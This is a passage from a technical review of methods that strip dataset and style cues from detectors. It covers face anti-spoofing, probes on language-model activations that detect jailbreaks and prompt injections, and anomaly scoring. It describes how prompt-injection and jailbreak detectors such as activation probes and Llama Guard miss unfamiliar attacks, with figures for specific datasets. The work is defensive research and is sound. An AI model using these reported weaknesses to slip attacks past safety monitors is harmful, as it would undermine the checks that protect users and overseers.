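where uᵢ is the liveness vector of picture i and vⱼ is the identity vector of picture j. The loss is zero only if every liveness vector is at right angles to every identity vector. After training, the typical cosine between the two kinds of vector was about 0.075, compared with 0.2 without the constraints.

A liveness vector can still contain identity even if it is at right angles to the identity vector. Suppose U, which produces the liveness vectors, records who the person is along the first axis, and V, which produces the identity vectors, records it along the second. Every pair of vectors is then at right angles, but both contain the identity. Yang and colleagues added a confusion loss that applies a penalty when the identity classifier recognises people from liveness vectors. However, that classifier is trained on V's vectors, so it would use the second axis and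 miss the information on the first. A better check would be to train a new classifier on the liveness vectors and measure how often it identifies the right person.

The method also varies the style of its training pictures. Within the network, each channel of features has a mean and a standard deviation, which largely reflect properties such as colour and contrast. The method gives one picture the means and standard deviations of another:

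f' = σ₂ (f − μ₁) / σ₁ + μ₂

In the spoof detector, it exchanges these values only between two live faces or between two spoofs, because exchanging them between a live face and a spoof could transfer evidence of the spoof and make the label wrong.

Yang and colleagues tested the components with MSU-MFSD as the unfamiliar dataset. Adding the identity network to the basic detector lowered the HTER from 12.1% to 7.9%. When the detector already had the style exchange and a module for reducing sensitivity to style, adding the identity network lowered the HTER from 6.7% to 3.8%. But with the style exchange alone, it lowered the HTER only from 9.2% to 8.7%, so its benefit depends on the other components.

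The finer partition seemed most useful with few training datasets. After training on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, the detector had an HTER of 11.1% on CASIA-FASD, less than half the 24.1% of the best earlier method in the comparison. The improvement on OULU-NPU was smaller, from 18.5% to 17.0%.

Training on more people also helped. Yang and colleagues replaced one of the usual training datasets with CelebA-Spoof, which has 27,260 people. In one version of the detector, this lowered the HTER on MSU-MFSD from 3.1% to between 1.8% and 2.4%, depending on which dataset they replaced. CelebA-Spoof probably also has more varied cameras and attacks, so the number of people may not be the only reason for the improvement.

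### Training against a classifier that names the source

Domain-adversarial training addresses the weakness in the identity example because the nuisance classifier learns from the same features that the detector uses. The method has three networks. A feature extractor produces a vector, a spoof classifier labels it live or spoof, and a discriminator is trained to predict its source.

The discriminator adjusts its weights to name the source more accurately. The extractor adjusts its own weights to reduce

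L(spoof) − λ L(source)

where L(spoof) is the spoof classifier's loss, L(source) is the discriminator's loss and λ sets how much weight the second has. The minus sign rewards the extractor when the discriminator fails. If training succeeds, the discriminator does no better than guessing.

A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator usually implements the minus sign. It passes features forward unchanged but reverses the sign of the gradient that flows back to the extractor. If a larger value of some feature would help the discriminator, the extractor therefore learns to make that value smaller.

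*Decoupled Representation Learning for Face Presentation Attack Detection under Smart Glass Capture* (2026) applies this technique to smart-glasses cameras, where brightness and blur vary widely. It sorts the training pictures into nine groups by simple image statistics, so it doesn't need dataset labels. One branch of the network learns to predict a picture's group, and gradient reversal discourages the attack-detection branch from encoding that group.

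This works only if the source and the label are unrelated. Suppose live faces make up a quarter of the pictures in one dataset and half in another. If the features reveal nothing about the source, any classifier must accept the same share of pictures as live in both, so its error rates in the two datasets will add up to at least 25 percentage points. Developers can avoid this problem by sampling equal numbers of live faces and spoofs from each dataset, but balancing the types of spoof is harder. If only one dataset contains masks, the evidence for a mask also identifies the dataset, so training the extractor to hide the source pushes it to remove that evidence.

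*Rethinking Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing* (2023) argues against forcing all the datasets into one cluster, because the spoof classifier may then rely on accidental correlations that don't hold in other datasets. Its method, SA-FAS, keeps the datasets apart and trains the network so that the change from live to spoof points in the same direction in each.

The results favour this argument. MADDG, an adversarial method from 2019, had an average HTER of 23.1% in the leave-one-dataset-out test, compared with 7.8% for SA-FAS. But networks and training methods also improved in the four years between them, so the figures do not isolate the effect of keeping the datasets apart.

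### Orthogonal decomposition with a vision-language model

Even if the datasets are kept apart and the change from live to spoof has the same direction in each, all the scores in one dataset may be higher than in another, so no single threshold works for both. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Group-wise Scaling and Orthogonal Decomposition for Domain-Invariant Feature Extraction in Face Anti-Spoofing*, attribute much of SA-FAS's remaining error to such offsets in scores.

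Their method, GD-FAS, builds on CLIP, a model that places pictures and captions in the same feature space. CLIP's text encoder turns descriptions of live and spoof faces into vectors. The method then splits each picture's vector in two:

1. Turn the text vectors into an orthonormal basis with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each vector its overlap with the earlier ones.
2. Project the picture's vector onto this basis. The result is the invariant part.
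3. Subtract the invariant part from the original vector. What remains is the domain-specific part.

One loss pulls together the domain-specific parts of image features from the same dataset and pushes apart those from different datasets. This encourages the network to encode the dataset in directions orthogonal to the text vectors. Training also gives more weight to combinations of dataset and label that currently have a high loss, to keep the detector from performing poorly on difficult groups.

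The projection would not change any decision if applied to a finished network, even though it looks like nuisance removal. GD-FAS labels a picture by taking the inner product of its vector with each text vector, and any part of the picture's vector at right angles to the text vectors adds nothing to those products. Suppose the text vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the picture's vector is (0.5, 0.7, 2.0). The inner products are 0.5 and 0.86, with or without the third number. Any benefit must therefore come from training the network to put dataset differences in directions the classifier ignores.

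In Jung and colleagues' tests, their CLIP-based detector had an average HTER of 3.6% without either new component. Weighting difficult groups alone lowered it to 3.3%, the orthogonal decomposition alone lowered it to 2.4%, and both together lowered it to 1.8%. Even without the decomposition, the detector was far better than SA-FAS, so most of its lead over the older methods seems to come from the underlying model and the text.

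Researchers disagree about how much the text contributes. Guo and colleagues argue that words such as "real" and "spoof" carry little meaning for CLIP when applied to faces, and that a single description cannot cover every kind of attack. They instead create a description for each picture. *From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) also argues that binary labels are too limited, and gives a multimodal language model tools to examine the picture.

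Feng and colleagues use no text. They compared 15 pretrained vision models and found that DINOv2 with registers, a version that produces cleaner attention maps, worked best. With their changes to training, it outperformed existing methods on both the standard test and a test with only two training datasets. They also note that vision-language models often need more computation, which matters on a phone.

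### What the current error rates mean

The table gives average HTERs from the leave-one-dataset-out test. *DINOFAS* (Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the most recent system, scores a face by its distance from a learned point that represents live faces.

| System | Main approach | Average HTER |
|---|---|---|
| MADDG, 2019 | Adversarial training | 23.1% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Three separate encoders | 11.3% |
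| SA-FAS, 2023 | Aligned change from live to spoof | 7.8% |
| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Orthogonal liveness and identity | 6.3% |
| GD-FAS, 2025 | Orthogonal decomposition in CLIP | 1.8% |
| DINOFAS, 2026 | Distance from a live-face point | 9.1% |

The 2026 system is not necessarily five times worse than the 2025 one, because the papers evaluate their detectors differently. Jung and colleagues report the best result from any round of training, using the threshold that gives the lowest error. Yang and colleagues test their detector on the supposedly unfamiliar dataset during training and keep the version that does best on it. Ibrahim and colleagues set their threshold on validation data.

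The choice of training round can greatly affect a detector's reported error. FLIP, an earlier detector based on CLIP, was competitive in Jung and colleagues' comparison only if they stopped its training early, and its error rose considerably afterwards. A developer without labeled data from the new setting would not know when to stop. GD-FAS was more stable, so its reported figure may overstate its performance less than FLIP's does.

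The standard test has also become so easy that it no longer separates the best systems. With CelebA-Spoof as additional training data, GD-FAS reached an HTER of 0.95% and a competitor 0.91%. Because MSU-MFSD has only 440 videos, a few recordings may account for differences of this size. On a different set of three collections, GD-FAS had an average HTER of 5.9%, which suggests that its error rates are not as low on all datasets as on the usual four.

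Training on synthetic faces is harder still. Ibrahim and colleagues trained DINOFAS only on SynthASpoof, a synthetic collection that avoids the privacy problems of real faces. DINOFAS had an average HTER of 21.4% on the four real collections, the lowest of the systems they compared.

### Modelling live faces only

All these methods learn from examples of spoofs, and new kinds keep appearing. *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks* (2025), for instance, describes stretchable nylon masks meant to fool smartphone identity checks. It tests five existing detectors that were not trained on such masks.

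One-class methods need no spoof examples because they model only live faces and score how far a new face departs from them, much as the inspection systems do with correct products. *Unseen Face Presentation Attack Detection Using Class-Specific Sparse One-Class Multiple Kernel Fusion* describes an early version that could build a separate model for each user from recordings made at enrolment. This removes most of the variation between people without any projection, but a user's few recordings will rarely cover many cameras or lighting conditions.

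DINOFAS scores a face much as a one-class method does, by its distance from a point that represents live faces. It scales the feature vector and this point to length one, so the distance can range from 0 to 2. Training pulls live faces to within about 0.5 of the point (an angle of 29 degrees) and pushes spoofs beyond 1.6 (106 degrees). Since it uses these spoofs to learn which features should be far from the point, it may still miss an attack unlike any of them.

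*Multi-Modal Face Anti-Spoofing via Cross-Modal Feature Transitions* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that a detector can recognise unseen attacks by learning what live faces have in common. But the studies it cites also grouped spoofs during training, so they are only indirect evidence for methods that use no spoofs.

UFDANet, a one-class method by Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025), allows a more direct comparison. The table gives HTERs after training on MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, though UFDANet was trained only on the live faces in those datasets.

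| Method | Test on CASIA-FASD | Test on OULU-NPU |
|---|---|---|
| UFDANet, live faces only | 21.7% | 21.9% |
| Yang and colleagues, live faces and spoofs | 11.1% | 17.0% |
| GD-FAS, live faces and spoofs | 2.2% | 3.8% |

The one-class method does much worse here, although differences in the underlying networks account for part of the gap. These datasets contain prints and replayed videos, and the other two methods were trained on the same general types of attack. Spoof examples evidently help a detector learn which differences from a live face indicate a spoof. A one-class method trains without them, so it may rate a live face under unfamiliar lighting as just as unusual as a photograph.

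UFDANet did better on HKBU-MARs, a collection of realistic 3D masks, with an HTER of 5.6%. Chen and colleagues obtained 16% to 22% on CelebA-Spoof after training on prints and replays, but the test sets, training data and networks all differ. A fair test would train a one-class and a two-class detector with the same network and live faces, then compare them on a kind of attack neither had seen. The current results show that one-class methods can detect unfamiliar masks, but not that they do so better than detectors trained on other spoofs.

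### When the attacker chooses the camera, screen and lighting

The benchmarks contain spoofs that researchers recorded in advance under conditions they chose. A real attacker can try several screens, distances and lamps, and keep the combination that works. In a remote identity check, the attacker may also choose the phone.

This makes average error rates less informative. Suppose a test contains ten kinds of setup in equal numbers, and the detector misses 1% of spoofs in nine of them and 60% in the tenth. The average miss rate is only 6.9%, but an attacker who finds the tenth setup will succeed more often than not. Reporting the miss rate for the worst setup alongside the HTER would therefore be useful, though it would cover only the setups that researchers thought to record.

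*Securing Face Liveness Detection Using Unforgeable Lip Motion Patterns* (2021) describes an attack on popular commercial face recognition services and typical liveness checks. The researchers chose the display equipment and its arrangement, and got past both kinds of system without knowing how they worked internally. The commercial systems have probably changed since then, but the experiment shows that an attacker can find conditions in which a detector fails without understanding the detector.

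Removing nuisance variation can make it easier for an attacker to find conditions that hide a spoof. A detector trained to ignore blur and dim light will give fewer false alarms in a dark room. But blur and dim light also hide the paper texture and moiré that reveal a spoof, so an attacker has a reason to create those conditions.

Methods that correct a picture's style carry a similar risk. *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* (2024) describes a detector that replaces the style of an unfamiliar picture with a mixture of styles learned during training, giving the most similar ones the most weight. This could help when an honest user has an unusual camera. But if a spoof differs from a live face mainly in colour or contrast, the correction might make the spoof look more like a live face.

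A detector could withhold a decision when a picture is too dark or blurred to show evidence of a spoof, and prompt the user to move into better light. This limits the conditions an attacker can choose, but also inconveniences honest users in dark rooms or with old phones.

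## Removing dataset identity from detectors of malicious prompts

A jailbreak wraps a forbidden request in a story or role-play so that a language model will answer it. A prompt injection hides an instruction in material that the model reads while doing something else, such as an email it has to summarise. Developers usually train detectors of such inputs on public datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. The prompts differ in format, length and style from one dataset to another, and these differences are the nuisance variation here.

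### Reading attacks from a model's activations

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 numbers. The last token's vector can reflect the whole prompt because the model computes it from all the tokens before it.

A probe is a small classifier that takes such an activation, h, as its input. The usual kind is logistic regression, which computes

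p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b so that p is close to 1 for malicious prompts and close to 0 for benign ones. The language model stays unchanged, and the probe adds very little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes of this kind on 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The attacks include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and injections in emails, code and the output of software tools. The benign prompts include questions, writing tasks and emails from Enron. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17. Six of these contain only malicious prompts, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both.

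If all the examples in a dataset have the same label, any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. For example, if every Enron email in the training data is benign, a probe can learn to treat email headers as a sign that a prompt is benign. It will then do very well on other Enron emails but may miss an attack that arrives by email.

A detector can be highly accurate and still respond to a property that has nothing to do with malice. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a simple example. Let T be 1 for a malicious prompt and 0 for a benign one, and let N be 1 if the prompt is a role-play and 0 otherwise. The scores T and T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of 100%, since every malicious prompt scores at least 1 and every benign prompt at most 0.5. But turning a benign question into a role-play raises only the second score.

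*False Sense of Security* (2025) tested whether probes rely on such patterns. In one experiment, the benign training prompts came from Dolly, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from one of four attack collections. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the original prompts, but only 18–37% accurate on versions that controlled for the wording patterns. They had mostly learned how instructions were phrased and which trigger words they contained.

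*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reached a more moderate conclusion. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, its probes for harmful requests clearly outperformed detection based on the words alone. The probes lost much of that advantage on an independent set, where they flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful.

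### Holding out whole datasets

In ordinary cross-validation, researchers split all the prompts at random into, say, five parts, train on four and test on the fifth. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, also used to test face detectors, prevents this by keeping the test dataset out of training.

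For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin measured an AUROC of 99.6% in cross-validation and 91.2% with each dataset held out in turn, a gap of 8.4 percentage points. The gap was 8.0 points for Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 for Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 for Qwen-3.5-2B. These are fairly small open models, but a partial test of the larger Llama-3.3-70B gave a held-out accuracy of 82.5% to 83.0%, hardly better than the 8B model's 81.8%.

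Six datasets come with an official test set, which allows a comparison for each source:

| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy, dataset in training | Accuracy, dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (jailbreaks, injections) | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (jailbreaks, role-play) | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (emails) | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
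| SafeGuard (context manipulation) | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset (instruction override) | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences mean little. For Enron, the drop means the share of harmless emails flagged rose from under 1% to 17%.

Results for similar attacks also varied widely, even though the probe had done well in cross-validation. It caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It caught 98.9% of the tool-output injections in InjecAgent when it used Llama-3.1-8B but none when it used Qwen-3.5-2B.

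The gap does not exist only because many datasets contain a single class. It was 12.5 points when Fomin repeated the comparison on five mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of its prompts are malicious. The overall gap is smaller, at 8.4 points, partly because it includes benign sources such as Dolly, on which the probe is nearly perfect either way.

Format doesn't explain the whole gap. A held-out dataset often contains a new kind of attack as well as a new style, and a probe may miss the attack because it was never trained on that kind. When Fomin held out AdvBench and HarmBench together, which removed all the plain harmful requests from training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. (*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) similarly holds out one type of jailbreak at a time.) So even removing format perfectly would probably not close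 the gap completely.

The pooled AUROC also combines scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset, so offsets between the probes' scores lower it, just as mixing bright and dim pictures did in inspection. But ranking within a dataset was sometimes poor too. Among the datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, the AUROC ranged from 99.4% on SafeGuard to 65.5% on BIPIA.

Despite these weaknesses, the probe was competitive with existing filters. At a threshold that flagged 3.0% of benign prompts, the same rate as Meta's Llama Guard, it caught 60.4% of indirect injections, while Llama Guard caught 27.4%. But Llama Guard caught 97.4% of harmful requests, and the probe caught only 63.9%.

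### Erasing an attribute from the activations

If a probe relies on dataset identity, an obvious remedy is to remove that information before training. Language researchers call this concept erasure, and developed much of it to stop classifiers from using a person's gender. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), introduced by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, repeats three steps:

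1. Train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute.
2. Project the classifier's weight directions out of every vector, which makes that classifier useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the remainder, and stop when it does no better than always guessing the most common group.

The repetition is necessary because several directions can each carry part of the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) makes the same point about language models and recommends training a new probe after any such removal before drawing conclusions.

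Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on word vectors that a linear classifier could sort into male-associated and female-associated words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, the accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. But a neural network with one hidden layer still recovered the gender association with 85.0% accuracy.

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) obtained comparable protection against linear classifiers with a single projection along the difference between the two groups' averages. *LEACE* (2023) explains why this can work, proving that a linear predictor can do no better than a constant answer exactly when all groups have the same average vector. The result covers losses that are convex in the prediction, including the one that logistic regression minimises. With these losses, replacing every vector by its group average never increases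 a linear predictor's average loss, and if the averages are equal, the predictor then receives the same input every time and can only give a constant answer.

This means that inter-dataset variability compensation (IDVC), the speaker-recognition method that removes differences between subset averages, gives the same guarantee if it removes all of those differences. LEACE reaches equal averages while changing the vectors as little as possible. Its formula is

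x' = x − W⁺ P W (x − μ)

where μ is the overall average. The matrix W rescales the space so that the data vary equally in every direction, P projects onto the rescaled directions along which the group averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. In one experiment, erasing 18 grammatical categories took away 17 dimensions, while INLP had taken away 360 after 20 rounds and still not finished.

Erasure guarantees only that a linear classifier can't identify the dataset. Suppose a feature takes the values −2 and 2 equally often in one dataset and is always 0 in another. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression can't use the feature to tell the datasets apart, but the feature's square identifies the dataset every time. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to compute the averages. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) therefore estimates the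 directions on one set of data, trains the classifier on a second and tests it on a third.

An attribute can also become unpredictable overall but remain predictable within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of biographies in which gender is unpredictable across all professions but still predictable among nurses. They refine their method by training the classifier in each round on the members of one randomly chosen profession.

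### Removing the dataset directions from the prompt detector

Fomin first tested whether a linear classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from, using the same activations as the probe, and it was right 89.1% of the time. Fomin then projected out the 16 directions the classifier relied on most and repeated the leave-one-dataset-out test. Since a linear classifier for 17 datasets needs at most 16 directions, this amounts to about one round of INLP.

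Held-out accuracy fell by 1.75 points. As a control, Fomin removed 16 random directions ten times, and accuracy fell by 0.02 points on average. So the loss came from the particular directions removed, not from having fewer dimensions.

Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets than it did on average. It rose by 21.4 points on LLMail, a collection of email injections, and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. LLMail is almost ten times larger than InjecAgent, so the other datasets must have lost accuracy on balance to produce the overall loss. The changes on LLMail and InjecAgent are hard to interpret because both datasets contain only attacks. A projection that raised or lowered all of a dataset's scores would also change its accuracy, without making the probe any better or worse at telling attacks from benign text.

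The test may even have favoured the projection. The dataset classifier distinguished all 17 datasets, so the directions apparently reflected the held-out dataset too. That information would be unavailable for a truly new source of prompts.

The loss of accuracy suggests that the removed directions also held evidence of attacks. Fomin measured this overlap with the method Cao and colleagues used for product defects, but with the probe's weights in place of the residual. The removed subspace held 9.2% of the squared weights, more than twenty times the 0.4% held by random subspaces of the same rank. Fomin calls this consistent with overlap, not proof that the two kinds of information are inseparable. A probe may put weight on dataset directions because they help to detect attacks or because they are shortcuts in the training data, and we can't tell which from the share alone. The accuracy lost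 on unfamiliar datasets is better evidence that some of the weight was useful.

### Why the labels get in the way

None of the Enron emails are malicious, but about 52% of the other prompts are. Linearly erasing whether a prompt comes from Enron makes the average Enron email identical to the average of all the other prompts. Because that average mixes benign prompts and attacks about equally, erasure moves the harmless emails about halfway towards the attacks.

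He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that this conflict is unavoidable. Let β be the share of malicious prompts in one format minus the share in the other. Suppose that erasure succeeded within each label, so that malicious prompts have the same average m₁ in both formats and benign prompts have the same average m₀. The overall averages of the two formats then differ by

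β (m₁ − m₀)

Erasing the format from the data as a whole requires this difference to be zero. If β is not zero, m₁ must equal m₀, and a linear probe can no longer detect attacks. Alternatively, m₁ and m₀ can stay different, but the format then remains detectable within at least one label. To erase the format both overall and within each label while keeping attacks detectable, both formats must contain the same share of attacks.

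He and colleagues' remedy, task-conditional LEACE, removes only the differences among examples with the same label. They tested it on chest X-rays, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The method recovered most of the diagnostic performance that ordinary LEACE had lost. Among patients with the same diagnosis, it concealed the tube about as well as ordinary LEACE did.

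For prompts, this would mean comparing benign datasets only with benign ones and malicious datasets only with malicious ones, which none of Fomin's remedies did. Comparing them this way would stop erasure from moving emails towards attacks, but erasure could still remove the evidence of an attack that occurs in only one dataset, as with masks in face anti-spoofing. The brightened and darkened photographs in industrial inspection avoid this problem because the product stays the same in every copy, whereas two prompt datasets differ in content as well as format.

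### Seven remedies, none of which closed the gap

The projection was one of seven methods that Fomin tried, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The table gives the change in held-out accuracy.

| Remedy | Change, in points |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training against a dataset classifier | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 dataset directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
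| Weighting by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Giving the kinds of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

The 8.4-point gap is in AUROC and these changes are in accuracy, so they cannot be subtracted from each other. Still, the largest improvement is small next to the drops of 17 to 25 points on several individual datasets. Adversarial training was also unstable. It improved accuracy on BIPIA by 13 points but reduced it on Mosscap by 9. Fomin found no setting that was both better on average and consistent between runs, though the search was not exhaustive.

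The last remedy uses a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a much longer list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each ideally corresponds to one concept. Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets, then again with each one left out in turn, and called a feature a shortcut if leaving out any dataset cut its weight to half or less. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 (28%) were shortcuts for Llama and 22 (44%) for Gemma, though the share for Llama ranges from 14% to 56% depending on the cut-off.

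Deleting the 14 Llama features changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. This redundancy makes it hard to repair a probe by deleting individual shortcuts.

### Where removal has improved a probe

Results are more encouraging on tasks where researchers could label the nuisance separately from the target. Klein trained probes on activations from Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B to tell surgeons from nurses in short biographies, or negative product reviews from positive ones. In the training data, the person's gender, or the use of words such as "I" and "my", agreed with the correct answer 90% of the time. Klein then altered only that attribute in new texts and measured how much the probe's score changed.

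With Qwen, changing the gender moved an ordinary probe's score by 22% of the distance between the average scores for surgeons and nurses. Projecting out the gender differences within each profession reduced this shift to 7%. For first-person words, the shift fell from 17% to 7%. The AUROC stayed practically the same in both cases.

This is the within-label removal that He and colleagues recommend based on their proof. But the new texts came from the same collections as the training data, so the experiment does not test a probe on an unfamiliar dataset. Most of the effect also disappeared when Klein trained an ordinary probe on data in which the nuisance and the answer were unrelated. Where developers can collect benign and malicious prompts in the same format, training an ordinary probe on them may be simpler than erasure.

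Another way to isolate style is to rewrite each prompt, much as inspection methods alter photographs. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, compare how activations move when a prompt is paraphrased with how they move when its meaning changes. They look for directions v with a large value of

(vᵀ S₁ v) / (vᵀ S₂ v)

where S₁ summarises the movements caused by changes of meaning and S₂ those caused by paraphrasing. Directions with a small ratio are the nuisance directions. Changes of meaning lay largely outside them, which suggests that one could remove wording without losing much content. Dasgupta and colleagues used the method to identify which model had produced an activation, not to detect attacks.

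Removing the wording could be a mistake when detecting jailbreaks. A request for bomb-making instructions has the same goal whether the user asks directly or presents it as a scene in a film, but the film framing makes it a jailbreak. In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the framing from the goal and keep the framing.

### Detectors fitted to benign prompts

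Their detector, FrameShield, first uses a network to split an activation into a goal vector and a framing vector. The network learns this from pairs of prompts with the same goal in different framings, or different goals in the same framing. Farzam and colleagues then describe normal framing using about 1,200 benign prompts. They rescale the framing vectors so that benign prompts vary equally in every direction, remove the directions that accounted for 80% of the original variation, and use the squared length of the remainder as the anomaly score. The threshold is the 95th percentile of benign scores, so about one benign prompt in twenty should raise a false alarm.

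They compared FrameShield with JBShield, an earlier detector that also reads activations, on eight language models. They built the test prompts by having GPT-4.1 vary the goals and framings of existing prompts. When FrameShield used the last layer, its accuracy was 82% on Llama-3-8B, against 75% for JBShield, but only 58% on Llama-2-7B, against 73%. A version that chooses the most informative layer beat JBShield on all eight models. Its best result was 94% on Qwen2.5-7B, where JBShield reached 66%.

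The detector's description of normal framing uses only benign prompts, but the network that separates framing from goal was also trained on harmful prompts, and choosing the layer requires harmful examples too. The benign prompts came from the same collection as the main test, so that test doesn't measure how many false alarms the detector would raise on other text, such as Enron emails. The separation is also incomplete. For Llama-3-8B, the framing accounted for 22% of the variation in the framing vectors, and the goal still accounted for 18%.

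*What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) computes a jailbreak score without any training. The score comes from entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at a language model's intermediate layers.

Simple distance scores are particularly weak at detecting injections. Fomin tested a detector that compares a prompt's Mahalanobis distance from the average attack with its distance from the average benign prompt. Its held-out accuracy was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for the probe. It wrongly flagged only 7% of Enron emails, compared with 17% for the probe, but it caught only 34% of the LLMail injections, compared with 71%. An email with one malicious sentence is still mostly an ordinary email, so a detector trained only on benign prompts would probably have the same difficulty.

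Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects pose the opposite problem. *TERM* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) plotted Llama-3.1-8B's activations in three dimensions and found that different families of jailbreak occupied different regions, some of which overlapped with benign prompts that sound dangerous. The overlap might disappear in the full 4,096 dimensions. But because the attacks do not form a single cluster, a direction that separates one family from benign prompts may not separate another.

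## Ways of scoring what is left, and tests on shifted normal inputs

FrameShield removes the main directions of variation among benign prompts, not directions estimated from changed conditions. A detector built this way can still give a false alarm when conditions change.

### Nuisance directions and main directions

Suppose a factory's correct trays differ mostly in the colour of their pins, and the factory took all its training photographs under one lamp. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, will pick out colour as the main direction but will miss lighting, because it never varied in the photographs.

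Each tray in the table has three features, measured from the normal mean, that respond to pin colour, lighting and missing pins, in that order. The last three columns give the length of the feature vector after removing the colour direction, the lighting direction or both.

| Input | Features | Colour removed | Lighting removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tray, unusual colour | (4, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 | 4.00 | 0.10 |
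| Correct tray, new lamp | (1, 3, 0.1) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Tray with a missing pin | (1, 0.1, 1.5) | 1.50 | 1.80 | 1.50 |

If the detector removes only colour, the main direction of normal variation, the correct tray under the new lamp scores twice as high as the tray with the missing pin. A detector that removes only lighting raises a false alarm on an unusual colour instead. NFAD comes close to removing both. Its student network accounts for normal variation, its projection removes nuisance variation, and it uses a cosine to compare what is left.

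### Length and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest score is ‖r‖, the length of the remainder r. Ndiour and colleagues argued for this score because an unfamiliar input may land among the normal inputs once the detector compresses it to the main directions, and then only the part lost in compression reveals the anomaly. Near the output of one of their networks, 29 of 512 directions held 99.5% of the normal variation, which left 483 for the remainder.

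The length worked well at some layers and badly at others. Ndiour and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and used photographs of house numbers as abnormal inputs. Near the output, the length had an AUROC of 96.7%, against 95.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. At the next layer they examined, the length fell to 48.5%, no better than chance, while the Mahalanobis distance still reached 86.4%.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is

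D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean of the normal inputs and Σ is their covariance matrix. If the directions are uncorrelated, this divides each deviation by the normal standard deviation along that direction, squares the results and adds them up. A detector built on a classifier usually computes the distance to each class mean, with one shared Σ, and keeps the smallest.

Suppose the remainder has two components, which on normal inputs have means of zero and standard deviations of 3 and 0.1. A remainder of (3, 0.5) has a length of 3.04. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1² + 5² = 26, so the distance is 5.1, and nearly all of it comes from the second component. A remainder of (6, 0.1) is about twice as long, but its Mahalanobis distance is only 2.2.

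The same weighting can give a harmless change a very large score. If the training photographs were all taken under one lamp, the standard deviation along the lighting direction might also be 0.1. A new lamp that moves the features by 3 units then adds 900 to the squared distance. Within-class covariance normalization avoids this in speaker recognition because its covariance includes the variation between phones. A factory could do something similar by including altered copies of its photographs when it computes Σ.

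After the projection, the data have no variation along the removed directions, so the covariance matrix Σ has no inverse. The detector therefore has to compute the Mahalanobis distance within the remaining directions only.

### Weighting the residual in medical images

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026), in *MaRS*, compared plain length with inverse-variance weighting on medical images. They took feature vectors of 384 numbers from a general vision network and trained an autoencoder, which compresses each vector to 128 numbers and then expands it again. The score for the residual r is

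rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where Σ is the covariance of the residuals of normal images. The method needs no class labels.

Di Salvo and colleagues then examined which directions of the residual held the evidence of abnormality, using crops of cells from tissue slides as normal images and breast cells from a different kind of sample as abnormal ones. Fewer than a third of the directions held over 90% of the normal residual variance. For each direction, they divided the average squared residual of the abnormal images by that of the normal ones. This ratio was on average 1.64 times as large in the low-variance directions as in the high-variance ones. The high-variance directions dominate the residual's plain length, which obscures much of the evidence in the low-variance ones.

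The table gives AUROCs averaged over three runs. The new scanner, the new tumour types and the unrelated cells are all compared with the same normal tissue.

| Inputs to flag | Autoencoder, plain length | PCA, plain length | MaRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same tissue, new scanner | 86.5% | 92.1% | 93.4% |
| New tumour types or species | 77.8% | 82.9% | 83.4% |
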